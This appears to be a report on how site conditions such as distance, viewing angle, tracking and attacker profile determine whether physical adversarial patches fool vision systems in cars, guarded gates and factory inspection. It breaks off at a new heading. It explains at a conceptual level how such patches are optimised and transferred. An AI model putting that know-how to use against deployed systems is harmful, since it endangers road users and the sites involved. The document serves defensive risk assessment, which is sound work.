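# Deployment conditions that determine the practical impact of adversarial attacks on vision systems

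## How a printed pattern can change what a camera system does

An adversarial attack on a vision system is a deliberate attempt to make image-recognition software misread the scene in front of a camera. The attacker may use a printed pattern, a beam of light or a specially made object. Researchers have made such attacks work against software that reads road signs, detects pedestrians or spots vehicles from the air. Whether an attack would do harm at a real site depends on the site's deployment conditions, meaning the physical, technical and organisational facts that affect whether the attack works and what happens as a result. These include the height of the camera and whether a guard looks at the picture before a gate opens.

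*Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, credits Szegedy and colleagues with discovering the underlying weakness. Tiny, carefully computed changes to an image can make a neural network (the kind of trained model behind most image recognition) give a wrong answer while a person notices nothing. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker searches for the change that shifts the network's output furthest while staying within a set size limit. In the survey's illustration, a network identifies a robin with 98% confidence, then misclassifies the same photograph after each pixel is changed by at most 4 parts in 255.

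That attacker edits the image itself, but someone standing in a car park usually cannot. They have to change the scene, so that the camera records the change and passes it to the software.

### From the object to the action

When a car approaches a stop sign, sunlight reflected from the sign passes through the camera's protective cover and lens to the sensor, which turns it into raw readings. An image signal processor then converts the readings into a finished picture. The stages of a hardware processor are proprietary, according to *All You Need is RAW* (2021), and the user does not know how they behave. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks on individual camera types that exploit slight differences in how each one captures and processes an image, so the same pattern may work on one camera and fail on a different model mounted beside it.

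The finished picture goes to a detector, a model that finds objects in an image and gives each a label, a location and a confidence score. The system ignores any detection whose score falls below a set value, the confidence threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the sign normally scores 0.7. If a pattern lowers the score to 0.45, the detector still outputs a detection of the sign, but the system discards it and no later step uses it.

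A tracking or memory stage then links detections across successive frames and can keep an object on record through a short gap. A planning stage decides whether to slow down. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes a driving architecture that turns this decision into commands to the throttle, steering and brakes. Other camera systems share the early stages but differ in the later ones. A surveillance system typically tracks a person, attaches an identity to the track and then starts a recording or raises an alert.

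An attacker can break into this chain at several points. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, sort physical attacks on cameras by where the disturbance sits:

- in the scene, as with a patch on a sign or a poster on the road;
- in light that the attacker sends into the camera at the moment of capture, for instance from a laser or projector;
- on the camera's own front end, as with a sticker or a scratch on the lens cover.

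A doctored sign affects every vehicle that drives past it, while a damaged lens affects one vehicle wherever it goes and alters the image before any software runs. Attackers with privileged access can also tamper with training data or the model, but a printed patch needs only a line of sight to the camera, and Gupta and Passerone rate the capability it requires as low. Research has concentrated on attacks that manipulate the sensor's input, which account for 41 of the 48 studies of attacks on driving perception that Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed in *SoK*.

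In the driving pipeline that Khan and colleagues describe, each module relies on the correctness of the one before, so an unchecked misreading reaches the brakes. Several checks can stop it. The confidence threshold discards a weak false object but, as above, also discards a real one whose score has dropped too far. A tracker can bridge a few missed frames. Radar may register an obstacle that the camera missed, though it cannot read a sign. In slower settings, a person can look at the image. But a check that stops one error may prolong another. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) points out that missing a person in one frame may matter little if the tracker recovers their identity, whereas an attack that swaps two identities can create a wrong record that lasts long after the pattern has left the picture.

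### Patterns that survive the trip to the camera

The printed pattern in most of this research is an adversarial patch, which an attacker has optimised to make a vision model err when it is printed or displayed in the scene. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea. Its patch is obvious to a person, but it works against many backgrounds, so the attacker need not know the scene in advance. In the paper's demonstration, a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker of the patch next to the banana, the network's label changed to "toaster", with 99% confidence. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted digitally into other images as a control, was much less effective than the patch, so covering part of a scene with a toaster does not account for the effect.

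Printing an image and photographing it from a distance destroys much of what an optimiser can put into the digital version. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, and it reproduces the rest with some error. The camera then photographs the print at an angle, from a changing distance, in light the attacker did not choose, and adds noise. Adversarial examples computed for a single fixed image often stop working after minor changes like these.

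The standard remedy is expectation over transformation, which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A "transformation" is any change between the pattern as designed and the pattern as the camera records it, and "expectation" means an average. The attacker's program simulates a wide range of views of the pattern, varying the distance, rotation and brightness and adding camera noise and the slight colour errors a printer makes. It draws a random batch of these views and measures how strongly the model favours the wrong answer on average. Then it adjusts the pattern slightly to raise that average, draws a fresh batch and repeats. The resulting pattern need not be the best one for any particular view, but it works tolerably over most of the range.

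Athalye and colleagues first tried this on 1,000 digital images, each under 1,000 random simulated views, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of the photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59%. Making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a more visible alteration. The attacker must also guess which views a real camera will have, and if the guess about its angle is badly wrong, the alteration will have been optimised for the wrong views.

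It is not entirely clear how much the physical limits protect a site. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed decals for vehicle roofs viewed from above. In one configuration, the design had 256 elements across 2 metres, while each image pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. About seven elements therefore fall across each pixel (256 × 0.056 ÷ 2), and the camera averages away the fine detail, which weakens the attack. Limiting the design to colours that a particular printer could reproduce did not reliably weaken it. In simulation, this limit raised the attack's success against three of six models of one type and lowered it against several others. When the team printed the decals and photographed them, they detected no effect, but their test could only rule out success rates above 0.133. The simulation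 had predicted 0.121, so the result is consistent with an attack that works as well as predicted.

### The stop sign, and what came after

In the best-known physical attack, from the same period, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). A model classified the sign as a 45 mph speed-limit sign in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a moving car. They had built the model themselves, and they cropped each frame to the sign by hand before giving it to the model.

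The cropping drew an immediate objection because a model that labels ready-cropped images is only a classifier. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a full street scene first and rarely places its box exactly. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors on the same images and videos, and both detected the doctored signs about as well as clean ones. Lu and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that defeats a detector.

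They were right on the evidence available at the time, and the word "currently" in their title limited the claim to that period. Within a year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) had extended the sticker attacks to detectors, and *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) reported success rates of up to 92.4% at distances from 1 to 25 metres and angles up to 60 degrees either side. The weakness has persisted. In trials for *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), detection systems missed volunteers wearing printed patches but reliably found them without the patches.

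### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

A hiding attack makes the system miss an object that is there, such as a stop sign or an intruder. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. The 2018 work on detectors called these "disappearance" and "creation" attacks, and the terms still vary a little. On the road, a missed stop sign can lead a car to drive through a junction without stopping, and a falsely detected one can make it brake in moving traffic. In a control room, repeated false detections of people can cause staff to miss a real alarm.

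Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target model's internal parameters and can therefore compute directly which changes to the pattern will do the most damage. Eykholt and colleagues worked this way. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial product. Those without it can build the pattern on a model they do have and use it against the target, which is called a transfer attack. Transfer is one form of black-box attack, a term that also covers sending a system inputs and recording its outputs. The US standards agency's official taxonomy (NIST, 2025) also treats white-box and black-box attacks separately.

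Attacks usually work less well on systems they were not designed for. The toaster patch had some effect on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not designed it for, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published hiding attacks on four commercial car models, in 30 combinations of sign, attack method, source model and vehicle. The attacks failed in 28 of the combinations, for an overall success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet some of the same attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars. A low average across products is therefore only weak evidence that a particular product is safe.

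### Nine frames out of ten

Most published figures, including most of those above, are frame-level success rates, meaning the share of individual images in which the model makes the error the attacker wants. A site operator needs the system-level success rate, which is the share of complete encounters in which the whole system takes the wrong action or fails to take the right one. An encounter might be a car approaching a junction or a person walking across a yard.

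An attack's success rate on individual frames can differ greatly from its effect on what the car does. Suppose a camera takes ten frames of a stop sign as the car approaches, and a patch hides the sign in nine of them, for a frame-level success rate of 90%. The car still stops if the software detects the sign in the tenth frame while there is room to brake, and keeps the sign on record from then on. If that frame comes too late to brake, or the software requires three detections in a row before it acts, the car drives through the junction, although the frame-level rate is still 90%.

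For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed attack signs on a real road, recorded how often several detectors missed them at each distance, and fed those rates into a driving simulator with tracking, planning and control. The strongest attack fooled its detector 71.2% of the time, but none of the attacks caused a stop-sign violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, because the software was already tracking the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph that distance is about 15 metres, and one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. When the same team redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking and tracking, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

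The commercial cars in the 2024 tests commonly used spatial memorization, in which a vehicle remembers a detected sign until it has passed the sign's position. This makes hiding a sign harder than planting a false one, because a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once. An attack that works in 10% of frames would therefore be poor at hiding signs but might be excellent at making false ones appear. How the frame-level rate translates into overall success depends on how the particular system combines its frames.

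### Who sets the conditions

Deployment conditions fall into three groups, according to who controls them. The organisation that installs and runs the system (the deployer) sets some of them, such as the camera's mounting height.

The attacker sets other conditions, such as the size of the patch, and these are largely fixed once the patch is up. *AdvScene* (2026) centres its test method on this constraint, with the effect of a placed patch depending on the camera's path, the distance, the target's pose and the surroundings. Some conditions depend on both the deployer and the attacker. Viewing distance, for example, depends on where the deployer put the camera and where the attacker put the patch.

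Neither the attacker nor the defender controls the remaining conditions, such as the weather. Gupta and Passerone treat rain, fog, changing light and partial obstruction as factors that can amplify or mask an attack. A trial on one clear afternoon can therefore miss an attack that works only at dusk, or overstate the threat from one that fails in light rain.

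## Defining the harm, the attacker and the standard to be met

Before running a trial, an assessor should write down what counts as a failure, who could cause it and how often it may happen before the site has to change something. If they decide after seeing the results, they can make almost any result a pass. For example, if a patch hides a car in 30% of frames, they can argue that only accidents matter, and if the staged encounters then end in accidents, they can go back to judging by frames. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, describe a similar problem with metrics, where the same model may look more robust under one measure of accuracy than under another.

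### From "the camera can be fooled" to a failure statement

The claim that a camera can be fooled is true of nearly every vision system under some conditions, so no test could show it to be false. The car industry uses more exact procedures. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) combines two of them, one for accidental hazards and one for deliberate attacks. For an attack, the analyst writes a threat scenario that names the attacker, the means, the weakness and the expected outcome. In one of the paper's scenarios, an adversarial sticker on a vehicle makes the network register empty road, and the system fails to detect a collision threat.

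That is enough to rank the threat against others, but a tester still doesn't know where to park the vehicle, or how long the network may miss it before the run counts as a failure. A usable failure statement therefore needs an object, a place, a time window and a consequence.

For a camera that watches the entrance to a guarded yard, the failure statement might be that a car without a permit follows an authorised car through the north gate, no alert reaches the guard within 5 seconds of the car crossing the barrier line, and the yard now holds an unchecked vehicle. The limit is 5 seconds because, at this site, that is how long the guard has before the car reaches the loading bay. At another gate, the same missed detection might bring the barrier down on a car's roof, or merely leave a driver waiting at a closed exit. Each of these failures needs its own statement because their time windows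 and tolerable rates differ.

Phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, is harder to define. The statement has to specify an empty stretch of lane and how much braking is too much. Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), 25 metres apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car slows by 4 metres per second over one second and then holds its speed, the gap has shrunk by about 4 metres when the second driver reacts, and nobody gets hurt. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second travels 37.5 metres (25 × 1.5) before its driver brakes. Even if it then brakes equally hard, it hits the first car, because the gap was only 25 metres. Both events begin with a false detection, but only the second should count as a failure, so the statement should give the duration of the braking and the gap to the car behind.

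On a factory line, the failure might be that a casting with a crack longer than 2 millimetres leaves the inspection station on the conveyor for good parts. The system has perhaps a second to operate the reject arm, but the consequence may come months later in a customer's machine. If a pressure test further down the line would catch the crack, the failure should be defined as the cracked part leaving the factory. Inspection cameras also pass some cracked parts without an attack. The assessor therefore needs the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the attack minus the failure rate without it under the same conditions. If the camera normally passes 2% of cracked castings and passes 5% with an adversarial pattern in view, the attack gain is 3 percentage points.

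The three cases also differ in who can still prevent the harm. The guard can stop the car in the yard, and a driver can sometimes override phantom braking, but there may be nobody to catch a cracked casting. Hazard analysis in the car industry calls this factor controllability and rates it alongside severity and exposure (how often the dangerous situation arises). Pavlitska and colleagues give false obstacles the middling controllability rating, C2, because a driver may be able to regain control. They give misreadings from crafted inputs the worst rating, C3, because at the higher levels of automation there is no driver to take over.

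Exposure is a poor measure for attacks. How often an accidental hazard arises depends on traffic and weather, but an attacker can wait for the one hour in the week when the guard is alone. The industry's security analysis therefore drops exposure and rates how feasible the attack is, which depends on the attacker.

### Describing the attacker

Gupta and Passerone divide attackers by whether they have physical, remote or privileged access, and do not assume that one attacker has all three. An assessor who assumes that a vandal also has a research laboratory's skills and a maintenance engineer's access will find every site indefensible. For a patch or a similar physical attack, it helps to record six facts about the attacker: access to the scene or the lens, knowledge of the model, chances to rehearse, budget, willingness to be seen and legal exposure.

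Access to the scene and access to the lens are worth recording separately. Someone who can reach the lens can also paint over it, so a camera within arm's reach has a problem largely unrelated to adversarial patterns.

An attacker may know the deployed model, though deployers often assume otherwise. If the product runs a detector that anyone can download, the attacker has the same internal parameters as the deployer and can prepare a white-box attack without coming near the site. If the vendor has retrained a public model on its own images, the attacker can still get the original, which is probably a better basis for a transfer attack than an unrelated model. Even a secret model may be copied. Gupta and Passerone describe model extraction, in which an attacker sends a system many inputs and trains a copy on its outputs.

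The deployer should ask the vendor which model the product uses, and plan for a white-box attacker if the model is public or the vendor won't answer. Such an attacker may still not know the camera's image processing, the confidence threshold or the tracking rules. These gaps offer some protection, and the site test should measure how much.

Attackers who know little about a system can make up for it by rehearsing. Someone who buys or rents the target car can try patches on it in an empty car park for a week. A factory employee who sees which parts the line rejects can test attacks on the line itself and see the results immediately. A would-be intruder at a guarded building has less chance to rehearse, with only a few attempts, each of them on camera.

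The skill and money needed for an attack are disputed. In *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), of the European Commission's research centre, rebuilt GRAPHITE, a published method for generating patches that fool a traffic-sign classifier, and gave themselves white-box access. Their version succeeded in 75.37% of simulated views, close to the original's 77.53%. The figure fell to 54.97% when they used a different set of simulated views, and to between 7% and 18% when they combined errors in placing and colouring the patch with changes in brightness, saturation and perspective. They also tested patches printed on ordinary office paper on a real stop sign in a laboratory, where a small change in camera angle could decide whether the attack worked.

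The researchers had expertise in both AI and security but limited time, and they could not establish a stable process for making robust patches. They concluded that attacks on real roads would take considerable resources and knowledge. This result applies to a single method as it stood in 2023. Much of their effort went into filling gaps in the published code and its documentation, and later attackers can skip that work once somebody releases a working version. The difficulty of printing and placing the patch is likely to last longer.

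How visible an attacker must be often doesn't match the legal risk they take. A person in a patterned shirt is in full view but usually breaks no law. Putting a sticker on a road sign is an offence in many places, but it takes less than a minute at night. A driver who hides a number plate carries the evidence on the car and may break laws on obscured plates with every journey.

The profiles below are starting assumptions for three kinds of site, which an assessor should correct against local facts.

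| | Public road | Guarded building | Factory line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Vandal, or someone with a grievance against automated cars | Intruder, or driver without a permit | Employee or contractor who wants bad parts to pass |
| Access to the scene | Anyone, at any hour | The approach road, plus the attacker's own clothes and vehicle | Close and daily |
| Access to the lens | Possible on parked cars | Only if the camera is within reach | Easy for maintenance staff |
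| Knowledge of the model | White-box if the model is public, otherwise transfer | The same; a label on the camera may identify the product | Knows the reject rules, seldom the model's parameters |
| Chances to rehearse | Many, on a bought or rented car | Few on site, more if the product is on general sale | Many, with feedback from the reject bin |
| Budget | Small for copying a known patch, large for developing one | Depends on what the building holds | Small; mostly time |
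| Willingness to be seen | Low, but needs only a minute unobserved | Must pass the camera, so the pattern has to look ordinary | Must look like normal work |
| Legal exposure | Serious if caught, but hard to identify | Trespass or burglary, with video evidence | Dismissal or prosecution, from a short list of suspects |

A site may need more than one attacker profile. A factory that gives tours, for instance, has visitors with little access and no chance to rehearse an attack, and staff with ample access and many chances to rehearse.

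Published feasibility ratings need the same adjustment for local conditions. Pavlitska and colleagues rate the sticker-on-a-vehicle scenario as high impact and high risk overall. They rate its feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical proximity. These are analysts' judgements, made without a particular site in mind. An attacker can easily get close on a public road, so on that ground the feasibility rating looks too low there, but getting close may be the hardest part of the attack at a fenced site. The laboratory difficulties that Hamon and Junklewitz report are a reason to lower the rating in both places.

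The assessor should also ask whether the attacker has an easier way to get the same result. Hamon and Junklewitz note that random changes to a sign might cause a similar misreading, and they reason that an attack is unlikely if an easier one achieves as much. For example, an intruder who can walk in behind an employee doesn't need a patch. The test plan should therefore include simple methods, such as mud on a sign or a cardboard box over a person. But an easier method may also be noticed sooner. Drivers will soon report a missing stop sign, while a sticker on one may stay up for months because nobody thinks it matters. Hamon and Junklewitz also say that the calculation changes if someone can attack a whole fleet at once.

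### What the law and the standards require in December 2026

Assessors are most likely to encounter four documents in this area. Article 15 of the EU AI Act and UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity are law, while ISO/PAS 8800 and NIST's taxonomy of attacks are voluntary. None of them sets a numerical pass mark for resistance to adversarial attack.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure against attack to an "appropriate level", with technical safeguards that deal with adversarial examples where appropriate. The EU has postponed this duty through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports was in force by July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as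 biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products.

Nolte and colleagues explain that the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, must meet Article 15. The deployer must separately take technical and organisational measures so that staff use the system according to its instructions. A system is high-risk if, for example, it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it serves a listed purpose such as law enforcement and poses a significant risk. A camera that only detects cars at a private gate may well fall outside both groups. Under Article 2(2) of the Act, Article 15 does not apply directly to road vehicles covered by EU type-approval law. Machinery has its own safety rules, which matter for the factory line.

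"Appropriate" is vague, but Nolte and colleagues interpret it as depending on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and as allowing acceptable residual risk. They also infer a slightly lower standard for attacks than for accidents, because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own faults. Mud on a sign falls under the paragraph on robustness, which requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while a sticker put there on purpose falls under the paragraph on cybersecurity, which requires only that they be "resilient". They argue that the law covers the whole system, so a provider should assess each component and then combine the results, and a robustness score for the detector alone would not be enough. The Commission has asked European standards bodies for technical standards on both robustness and cybersecurity, which may set numerical thresholds,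 and the law will presume that a provider who follows an accepted standard complies.

*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), already binds vehicle manufacturers. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system before an authority can approve a vehicle type. It must also carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment, put proportionate protections in place and do "appropriate and sufficient testing". The authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, concentrating on the risks rated high, and must refuse approval if the manufacturer's own testing falls short. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK's approval authority, the VCA, describes the process as audit-based and gives its EU start dates as July 2022 for new approvals and July 2024 for existing ones.

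Whether the regulation covers a patch on a road sign is debatable. UNECE defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, and a printed sign does not clearly fit that definition. The annex of threats includes interference with sensors and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, giving the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The listed mitigation for such manipulation is preventing and detecting unauthorised access, which does not address a sticker on a public street. The better argument for including patches is a catch-all clause that requires the manufacturer to consider "any other relevant risk".

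The regulation requires approval authorities to share with one another the minimum performance levels they have adopted, so an individual authority may apply a numerical minimum even though the regulation sets none. The regulation largely does not cover companies that run fleets of automated vehicles. Manufacturers must manage risks from their suppliers, but a fleet operator is a customer, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British proposal from April 2026.

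ISO/PAS 8800 is a specification for AI in mass-produced road vehicles, which manufacturers follow by choice or because a contract requires it. The document, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), gives no detailed requirements for an acceptably low risk because, according to its introduction, the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The manufacturer instead builds an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in this particular vehicle is safe enough. The specification covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware faults, but leaves the hazard analysis to other standards. It does not cover roadside cameras, though their makers may use it as a reference. ISO already lists it as due for revision.

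NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, defines terms for attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. A deployer can use these terms in a contract so that the vendor and the tester mean the same thing by "white-box". The taxonomy is not binding and contains no test for a system to pass.

### Setting a number where the law gives none

The deployer therefore has to choose the limit. Limiting the system-level success rate per attempt, for a stated attacker profile, is more practical than starting from the harm the deployer will tolerate. Starting from harm requires an estimate of how often people will try, and Hamon and Junklewitz call the likelihood of such attacks hard to estimate. A limit on the success rate keeps that estimate separate, so it can be revised later.

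Suppose the deployer at the guarded yard will tolerate one unchecked car in ten years and expects five attempts a year. The tolerable rate is 0.1 cars a year, so at most 2% of attempts may succeed (0.1 ÷ 5). If attempts rise to twenty a year, the limit falls to 0.5%. A stricter limit takes more test runs to verify, so the deployer should check that it can run enough tests for the limit it has chosen. It should also limit the attack gain, because if a camera already misses many cars on an ordinary night, the effect of a patch can be hard to distinguish from its normal errors.

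A limit on the success rate per attempt can be misleading if the attacker can keep trying. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). To hold that chance to 10%, the site would need a success rate of about 0.2% per attempt, which may be lower than any available detector can achieve. But every failed attempt at this gate alerts the guard. If the guard permanently bars the driver after the second failure, the attacker's chance of getting in is about 4%, with the same camera and software.

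## Measuring the effect of distance, viewing angle and size

A detector receives a printed pattern only as pixels, and the number of pixels depends on the print's size, its distance from the camera and the viewing angle. A deployer can calculate this number from a site plan and the camera's data sheet before printing a patch, then use it to choose which positions to test. Testing is still needed to find the attack's success rate.

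### How many pixels a patch covers

As an object moves away, each pixel covers a larger area of it and records the average colour of that area, so detail is lost. Viewing the object at an angle squeezes the pattern in one direction. Many detectors also need an image of a fixed size, so the software first shrinks the camera's image, which averages neighbouring pixels and loses more detail.

One formula covers distance and angle, for a flat object near the middle of the picture:

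pixels across = focal length in pixels × object width × cosine of viewing angle ÷ distance

The viewing angle is 0° when the camera faces the patch squarely. The focal length in pixels measures how strongly the lens magnifies. It equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view. For an image 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, the focal length is 960 ÷ tan 30°, or about 1,663 pixels.

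With this camera, a patch 0.3 metres wide spans about 100 pixels at 5 metres (1,663 × 0.3 ÷ 5) and 25 pixels at 20 metres. If the software shrinks the picture to 640 pixels wide, the patch at 20 metres is 8 pixels across. Turning the patch 60° away from the camera halves its width to 4 pixels, because the cosine of 60° is 0.5, but leaves its height at 8.

The assessor should ask the vendor how the product resizes images, because not every system shrinks the whole image. For one detector in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the researchers cut each 2,048-pixel image into 640-pixel tiles, which keeps the detail.

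As with the roof decals, how much of a design's detail reaches the detector depends on how many of its elements share a pixel. Shrestha and colleagues treat texture finer than two elements per pixel as lost. In the example above, a patch with 64 elements across its width has 0.64 elements per pixel at 5 metres, so all of its detail can reach the detector. At 20 metres it has about 2.6 elements per pixel, and nearly 8 after resizing, so only its coarser shapes remain.

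Coarse shapes may still be enough to fool a classifier. *Seeing isn't Believing*, a 2025 paper on generating realistic patches (which shares its short title with the 2018 stop-sign study), tested patches of different sizes digitally against an image classifier. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels succeeded 19.32% of the time, compared with 97.75% for patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The larger patches also covered more of the picture, so the difference is not all due to detail.

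A longer lens shows both the real object and the attacker's pattern in more detail. At 20 metres, doubling the focal length increases the width of a 0.75-metre stop sign from about 62 pixels to 125, and that of the 0.3-metre patch from 25 to 50. In the simulations for *AdvScene*, zooming in raised the attack's success rate until the effect levelled off or the object's surroundings no longer fit in the picture. The deployer therefore has to test whether a longer lens helps the detector more than it helps the attacker.

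### The operational envelope

The operational envelope of a patch is the set of viewing conditions, such as distances and angles, under which that fixed patch succeeds. In the notation of *AdvScene*, θ is one viewing condition, which combines the camera's position relative to the object, the direction it points and its lens settings. Θ is the full range of conditions under study, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds under θ and 0 if it fails. The envelope is then

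E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Testers cannot try every combination of distance, viewing angle and size, so they sample conditions, group them into bins such as "1 to 3 metres, 15° to 45°", and report a success rate for each bin.

Filling those bins with a real camera is slow, and on a public road it can be dangerous. *AdvScene* instead moves a virtual camera through a reconstruction of the real place. The researchers photograph a scene from many positions and fit a three-dimensional model to the photographs using 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds the scene from many small, translucent blobs of colour. A computer can then render the scene from places where no camera stood. The researchers then pick one photograph, the anchor view, and use an existing attack method to design a patch that fools the vision model in that picture.

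Inserting the patch into the reconstruction is the hard step, because only the anchor view contains it. Many arrangements of blobs would look right only from that position, such as a film of colour floating in front of the sign. The software therefore recolours the blobs already on the object's surface, adds new ones for the fine pattern, and keeps the new ones close to that surface. It also compares other views with the original scene and penalises changes outside the patch. The patch then stays fixed while the camera moves.

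To check the method, the team attached printed patches to three real road signs and four real desk items, such as a laptop and a binder. They took about 305 photographs of each scene on average, estimated the camera's position for each one, and rendered the reconstruction from the same position. The attack counted as a success if the vision model, a classifier, gave the label the attacker had chosen. For comparison, they tried the usual shortcut, a flat overlay, in which software warps a picture of the patch to match the viewing angle and pastes it onto the image.

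| Distance | Viewing angle | Success rate, real camera | Success rate, reconstruction | Success rate, flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
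| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The overlay was least accurate at close range and a steep angle, where it predicted a 59.85% success rate but the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can stay legible at angles where very little of a real patch, fixed to a surface, is visible to the camera. An assessor who relied on overlays would therefore have greatly overestimated the threat in this position.

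The main result is 99.30% agreement between the reconstruction and the real camera. This figure is 100% minus the gap between their overall success rates, 45.96% for the reconstruction and 45.26% for the camera, so it is little evidence of accuracy at any particular position. Guessing 45% everywhere would score 99.74% on the same measure. Overestimates in some bins cancel underestimates in others, and a bin with few photographs hardly affects the total. Beyond 3 metres and within 15°, the reconstruction predicted 42.17% against a measured 24.70%, an error of more than 17 percentage points. The measure also compares rates rather than individual pictures, so the reconstruction could score perfectly even if the attack succeeded in different pictures in the renders and the photographs.

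Most road and surveillance cameras work at more than 3 metres, where the flat overlay was more accurate than the reconstruction. At that range the overlay's estimates were too low and the reconstruction's too high, so neither can replace a real camera. The team attributed the reconstruction's errors to the target covering fewer pixels, which makes small faults in the model matter more, and drew their later conclusions from near and medium distances.

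At viewing angles beyond 45°, the real success rate rises from 0.19% at under a metre to 66.89% at 1 to 3 metres, which is oddly higher than the rate for a nearly frontal view at the same distance. Each bin pools photographs of several objects, so one may contain mostly laptops and the next mostly stop signs. An assessor should separate the results by object.

### From tabletop objects to driving scenes

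The team then ran the method without physical checks on 59 scenes from CO3D, a public collection of everyday objects filmed from many sides. They rendered 2,457 views of each scene, varying nine properties of the view one at a time, including distance, height and camera tilt. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label worked best near the anchor view and quickly became less effective away from it. Attacks that only had to suppress the correct label, or hide the object from a detector, worked across a wider range of views but also weakened as the view changed. Rolling the camera about its viewing axis made little difference because the patch keeps its size and shape. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and oblique angles.

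The range of views over which a patch worked depended heavily on how the attacker prepared it. Patches designed for the anchor view alone had almost no range, while those designed over simulated changes of position and scale had a much wider one. Simulating only blur and image compression barely helped. A site test with a poorly prepared patch will therefore make the site look safer than it is.

For driving, the researchers used 28 scenes with traffic signs from a dataset recorded by Waymo's vehicle-mounted cameras. The attack tried to hide the sign from a detector, either YOLOv8 or RT-DETR, and the team reported the results as attack gain. The patches still hid signs from favourable positions, but the gain dropped faster than in the object scenes as the view changed. The envelopes were also lopsided because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only, so moving the camera in only one of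 the two directions makes the sign more oblique or pushes it towards the edge of the picture. The two detectors had different envelopes along the same route.

These driving results are better evidence for how an attack's success changes with distance, angle and size than for the exact range of conditions in which it works. The physical check tried to make a classifier output a chosen wrong label, whereas the driving scenes tested a hiding attack on detectors, and nobody photographed a printed patch in those streets. Changing one property at a time also leaves out combinations that a moving car routinely meets, such as a sign that is both further away and viewed more obliquely.

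### What real cameras have recorded

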